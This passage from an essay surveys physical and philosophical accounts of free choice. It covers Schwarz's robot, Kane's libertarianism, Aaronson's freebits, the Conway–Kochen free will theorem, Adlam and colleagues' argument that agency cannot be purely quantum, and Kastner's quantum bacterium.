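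Schwarz asks whether indeterminism would explain how an agent can have several options. If the laws of nature are chancy, an agent could have several options without being able to change history or those laws. But people don't regard a choice as the outcome of chance, and it hardly makes sense to ask how a chance process ought to turn out.

Schwarz explains the habit by describing how one might build a robot. The robot chooses between internal labels called motor commands. One command usually raises its left arm, but makes the arm press against a wall if there is one in the way. The robot can learn this by issuing commands at random early on and observing the results. Its database records what each command leads to, but not what makes the robot issue it. So from the robot's point of view, its choices have no causes, even though they are ordinary physical events.

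With this design, the robot can work out what an untaken act would lead to, whether or not its future is open. It would take the $10 bill, because nothing in its database lets it prove that it won't. The disadvantage is that the robot ignores anything its choice reveals about earlier events, so it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Hard choices and luck

Libertarians about free will believe that we have it and that it requires indeterminism. Robert Kane, one of the best known, thinks that only some free acts have to be undetermined. He calls these self-forming actions, in which a person is torn between two options and shapes their own character by choosing.

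In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked, and she wants both to help and to get to the meeting. He suggests that the conflict disturbs her brain in a way that magnifies quantum events, so that the past doesn't determine what she does. She is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

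The usual objection is that the result would be a matter of luck. If two businesswomen have exactly the same past, thoughts and efforts, but one stops to help while the other walks on, nothing about either woman explains the difference. Van Inwagen, who also thinks free will requires indeterminism, made a similar point by imagining that God rewinds the world to just before such a choice and lets it run again many times. If the person helps in about half the replays, it is hard to see how helping was up to them on any one occasion.

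Kane replies that success can depend on chance and still belong to the person who was trying. If an angry man swings his arm at a glass table and breaks it, he is to blame even though chance events in his muscles might have made the blow too weak. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody would be responsible, but it doesn't explain why she succeeded in one effort and not the other.

Kane's theory doesn't help an agent work out what its options lead to. The businesswoman already knows roughly what would happen if she stopped and if she walked on, or she wouldn't be torn. Chance affects her choice once she has reasons on both sides. It has no role in choices like Jack's, or the one between the two bills, where all the reasons favour the same option.

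### Unpredictable but not random

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) thinks Kane and others are wrong to look for freedom in quantum randomness. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei. If somebody replaced the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation, he says, nobody would seriously claim the robot had lost its free will.

Aaronson finds a gap in the common argument that free will is incoherent because every event is either determined or random, and neither kind is free. The argument overlooks that an event can be undetermined without having any known or knowable probability. He compares two bugs in a computer program. The first appears when a random number generator returns 3456, so the programmer can calculate how rarely it will cause trouble. The second appears when a user types 3456, and the programmer can't calculate this, since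 3456 may be the one number the user cares about. Economists call the second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight.

Aaronson calls a system free if nobody outside it could learn enough about it, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for its behaviour. He distinguishes this freedom from free will, which he thinks science can't fully address, but he thinks free will probably requires it.

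Quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities to anyone who knows a system's quantum state, so this freedom has to come from states that nobody can know. The no-cloning theorem makes such states possible by ruling out copying an unknown quantum state. Aaronson supposes that some particles still carry quantum states from the beginning of the universe, and that no large-scale event since then would have let an observer work out their probabilities. He calls these states "freebits" and suggests that they sometimes affect whether a neuron fires.

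The radiation left over from the early universe might contain freebits, but Aaronson himself raises two difficulties. The radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so conditions at that time might already fix its probabilities, and a person could be shielded from it. He remains sceptical of the whole picture and claims only that it is sensible and testable. It would be false if human brains turned out to be as predictable as digital computers with random number generators.

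Aaronson also suggests that our choices might help to select one microscopic history from the many that are compatible with everything that left a record. This resembles Cian Dorr's view of what would have been different if someone had acted differently.

This kind of freedom limits how well others can predict an agent, but it has little to do with how the agent compares its options. Anyone could copy the delivery robot's memory, so the robot isn't free in Aaronson's sense, but it still has to choose a road. A person whose neurons sometimes depend on freebits would be harder to predict, but wouldn't know any more about where the other road goes.

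### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen gave quantum physics a more direct connection to free choice. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, summarise their result as showing that if humans have free will, elementary particles have a small share of it too. By "free" they mean only that a choice or response isn't a function of what happened earlier. They make three assumptions:

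- SPIN: if an experimenter measures the squared spin of a certain kind of particle in three perpendicular directions, the results are always two 1s and one 0.
- TWIN: a pair of these particles can be prepared so that they give the same result when measured in the same direction.
- MIN: two distant experimenters can each choose their directions freely, and neither choice affects the other particle's response.

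The proof considers 33 particular directions, which form part of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions:

1. Suppose the past and the choice of directions determine how the particles respond.
2. By MIN, the second particle's response can't depend on the first experimenter's choice. The particle must therefore have an answer ready for each of the 33 directions.
3. By TWIN, the first particle must give the same answers.
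4. By SPIN, the answers must include two 1s and one 0 in each of the 40 sets.
5. Kochen and Ernst Specker had already shown that no list of answers does this, so the supposition is false.

The argument resembles Bell's but doesn't involve probabilities. Cator and Landsman (2014), in *Constraints on determinism*, conclude that it therefore needs fewer assumptions than Bell's original theorem, though at the time nobody had done the experiment with particles of this kind. They also note that assuming determinism for the particles but not for the experimenters is odd and makes the argument look almost circular. In their version, one underlying state determines both the settings and the results. They represent free choice by separately assuming that every combination of settings and hidden state is possible.

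Bohm's theory escapes the theorem because a particle's response can depend on the distant setting, contrary to MIN. Conway and Kochen hoped to rule out collapse theories as well. They argued that the random numbers could just as well be drawn up in advance, which would turn a chancy theory into a deterministic one. There are 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of choices, so a random sequence could be prepared for each one and the applicable sequence used. Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, found the mistake. Which sequence applies depends on both experimenters' choices, and MIN forbids a particle's response from depending on the distant one. The theorem therefore rules out only deterministic theories, and Goldstein and colleagues add that others had already reached this result.

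The theorem also has little bearing on free will. Aaronson suggests calling it the "freshly-generated randomness theorem", since dice-throwing machines could replace the experimenters. According to *Quantum Mechanics* (2010), choosing is something one does, whereas indeterminism can be entirely passive.

Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, later removed the experimenters' freedom from the assumptions. In his version, a computer goes through the 40 sets in a fixed order, stops at the first one for which the supposed list of answers doesn't contain two 1s and one 0, and measures the particle in those directions. The result has to contradict the list, without anyone choosing the directions. A superdeterminist could still object that something in the shared past might link each particle's answers to the distant setting. Kochen agrees that randomness doesn't help to establish free will,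 because tossing a coin to decide what to do doesn't. He looks to quantum correlations instead, and speculates that they might matter if the brain is a quantum network.

The theorem poses a problem for an agent that wants to know what another choice would have led to. If the theorem's assumptions are true, the past doesn't determine what an experimenter would have seen by measuring in other directions, whereas under deterministic laws it would.

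### Could an agent be made of nothing but quantum states?

The no-cloning theorem, which Aaronson needs to make agents unpredictable, also limits how they can think. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) say that an agent must build a model of its world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

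They illustrate this with a commuter who can walk to campus or take the bus. There is an 80% chance of rain. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. To compare walking with taking the bus, the commuter has to apply the same information about the weather and the timetable to two imagined journeys, which a computer would do by copying the information.

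A purely quantum system can't do this in general. By "purely quantum", Adlam and colleagues mean a system that never collapses and doesn't undergo decoherence, the process by which interactions make large systems behave classically. Suppose a machine can copy the states 0 and 1. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a combination of the two states follows from what it does to each:

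```
what the machine produces:   α|00⟩ + β|11⟩
two real copies:             α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩
```

The two lines agree only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails for every superposition of 0 and 1. This prevents the agent from copying unknown states in its environment to build a model. It could move a state into its memory instead, but the state would then no longer be in the environment, and a model of it would be useless unless other things there were in the same state. The agent also can't copy its model to try out different actions. If it applied two actions at once to a single copy, the result wouldn't show which outcome came from which action.

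Adlam and colleagues then give the agent as many perfect copies as it wants. It can now model its options, but it still can't reliably choose the best one. Suppose the environment contains many systems in the same unknown state, and the agent wants to put one of them into state 0. It can leave the system alone or flip it, which swaps 0 and 1. It tests each action on a separate copy and lets the two results control what it does to a third copy.

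If the unknown state is exactly 0 or exactly 1, this works perfectly. But suppose it is a combination that a measurement would find in state 0 three times out of four. Leaving it alone then succeeds 75% of the time and flipping it succeeds 25% of the time, so the agent should leave it alone. Because the agent never measures the test results, its action ends up as a blend of four cases:

| Results of the two tests | Weight | What the agent does | Chance of success |
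|---|---|---|---|
| Only leaving it alone works | 9/16 | Leaves it alone | 3/4 |
| Only flipping works | 1/16 | Flips it | 1/4 |
| Both work | 3/16 | An equal combination | 1/2 |
| Neither works | 3/16 | An equal combination | 1/2 |

The overall chance of success is 0.625. An agent that always left the system alone, without deliberating, would do better in this case. Adlam and colleagues prove that no quantum operation can pick the better action for every unknown state. Because quantum operations are linear, one that picks correctly in the clear cases must blend the actions in the others.

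Imperfect copies don't solve the agent's problem. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best general method makes two copies that score 5/6 each. The score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows, so an agent with more options to compare has worse information about each. Adlam and colleagues tested four designs on 26 states, and the designs' average scores for reaching the target were between 0.66 and 0.69. They leave open whether better designs exist.

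These difficulties disappear if the agent knows in advance that everything it deals with is in one of a few clearly distinct states, as decoherence ensures for large objects. So the result isn't evidence against the many-worlds interpretation, in which agents exist within branches that decoherence has already separated.

The result also isn't an argument for or against determinism. A system that never collapses evolves deterministically, so the agent that fails in these examples is deterministic. Adlam and colleagues say their idea of agency is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. An agent may even choose partly at random, as long as its modelling and selection aren't entirely random. Durham (2020), in *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems*, similarly ties freedom to an agent's ability to weigh its options. On this view, choosing between two nearly identical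 carrots is closer to a random process, so it is less free than choosing between a carrot and a pepper.

Aaronson's picture is compatible with this, because he doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer. A mostly classical brain could compare its options, with a few freebits only making the result unpredictable. Adlam and colleagues raise a harder question for Kane's theory, which describes many chance events during the effort to choose. They complain that he leaves the physical process vague. If someone torn between two acts is in a quantum combination of intending each, they ask how that person could start to consider a third act, which would need a new model.

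### A bacterium's choice

Kastner (2026), in *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems*, gives quantum events a much larger role. The Born rule gives the probability of each possible result of a quantum measurement. The philosopher Theodore Sider has objected that if our choices depended on quantum events, we would be "slaves to the Born rule", because our behaviour would have to match its statistics. Kastner thinks living things can avoid this constraint.

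Kastner's example is a bacterium that can move left or right and detects food on the right. At any moment, many molecules in many states could bring about the choice. Her simplified model has three molecules, three states in which a molecule is ready and three kinds of measurement, each with one result that sends the bacterium right and another that sends it left. Kastner proposes that the bacterium chooses the result it wants. The next time it chooses to go right, it will probably use a different molecule, state or measurement. Since the Born rule applies to a particular measurement on a particular state, she argues, repeated choices to go right needn't violate it. She accepts that a violation could show up with only three of each, but a real cell has vastly more.

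This doesn't seem to work, because the Born rule also gives probabilities for series of different measurements. Suppose the bacterium goes right 100 times in a row, using a different molecule and measurement each time, and the rule gives each result a chance of one half. The chance of all 100 is then about 1 in 10³⁰. Using different measurements would make this departure from the rule harder to detect, but wouldn't remove it. If the food had changed the molecules so that each result was very likely, the run would be unsurprising, but then the bacterium wouldn't need to choose the results.

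Adlam and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out Kastner's bacterium, which isn't purely quantum because it relies on measurements with random results. But their question still applies, since a bacterium that chooses must somehow compare left with right. Kastner leaves open how the cell senses the information in its molecules and how it brings about the appropriate measurement. In her example, nutrients arriving from the right make the bacterium prefer that direction, but this ordinary chemical signal would guide it equally well if physics were deterministic. Even if the bacterium could choose a quantum result, it wouldn't learn from that what it would find on the left.
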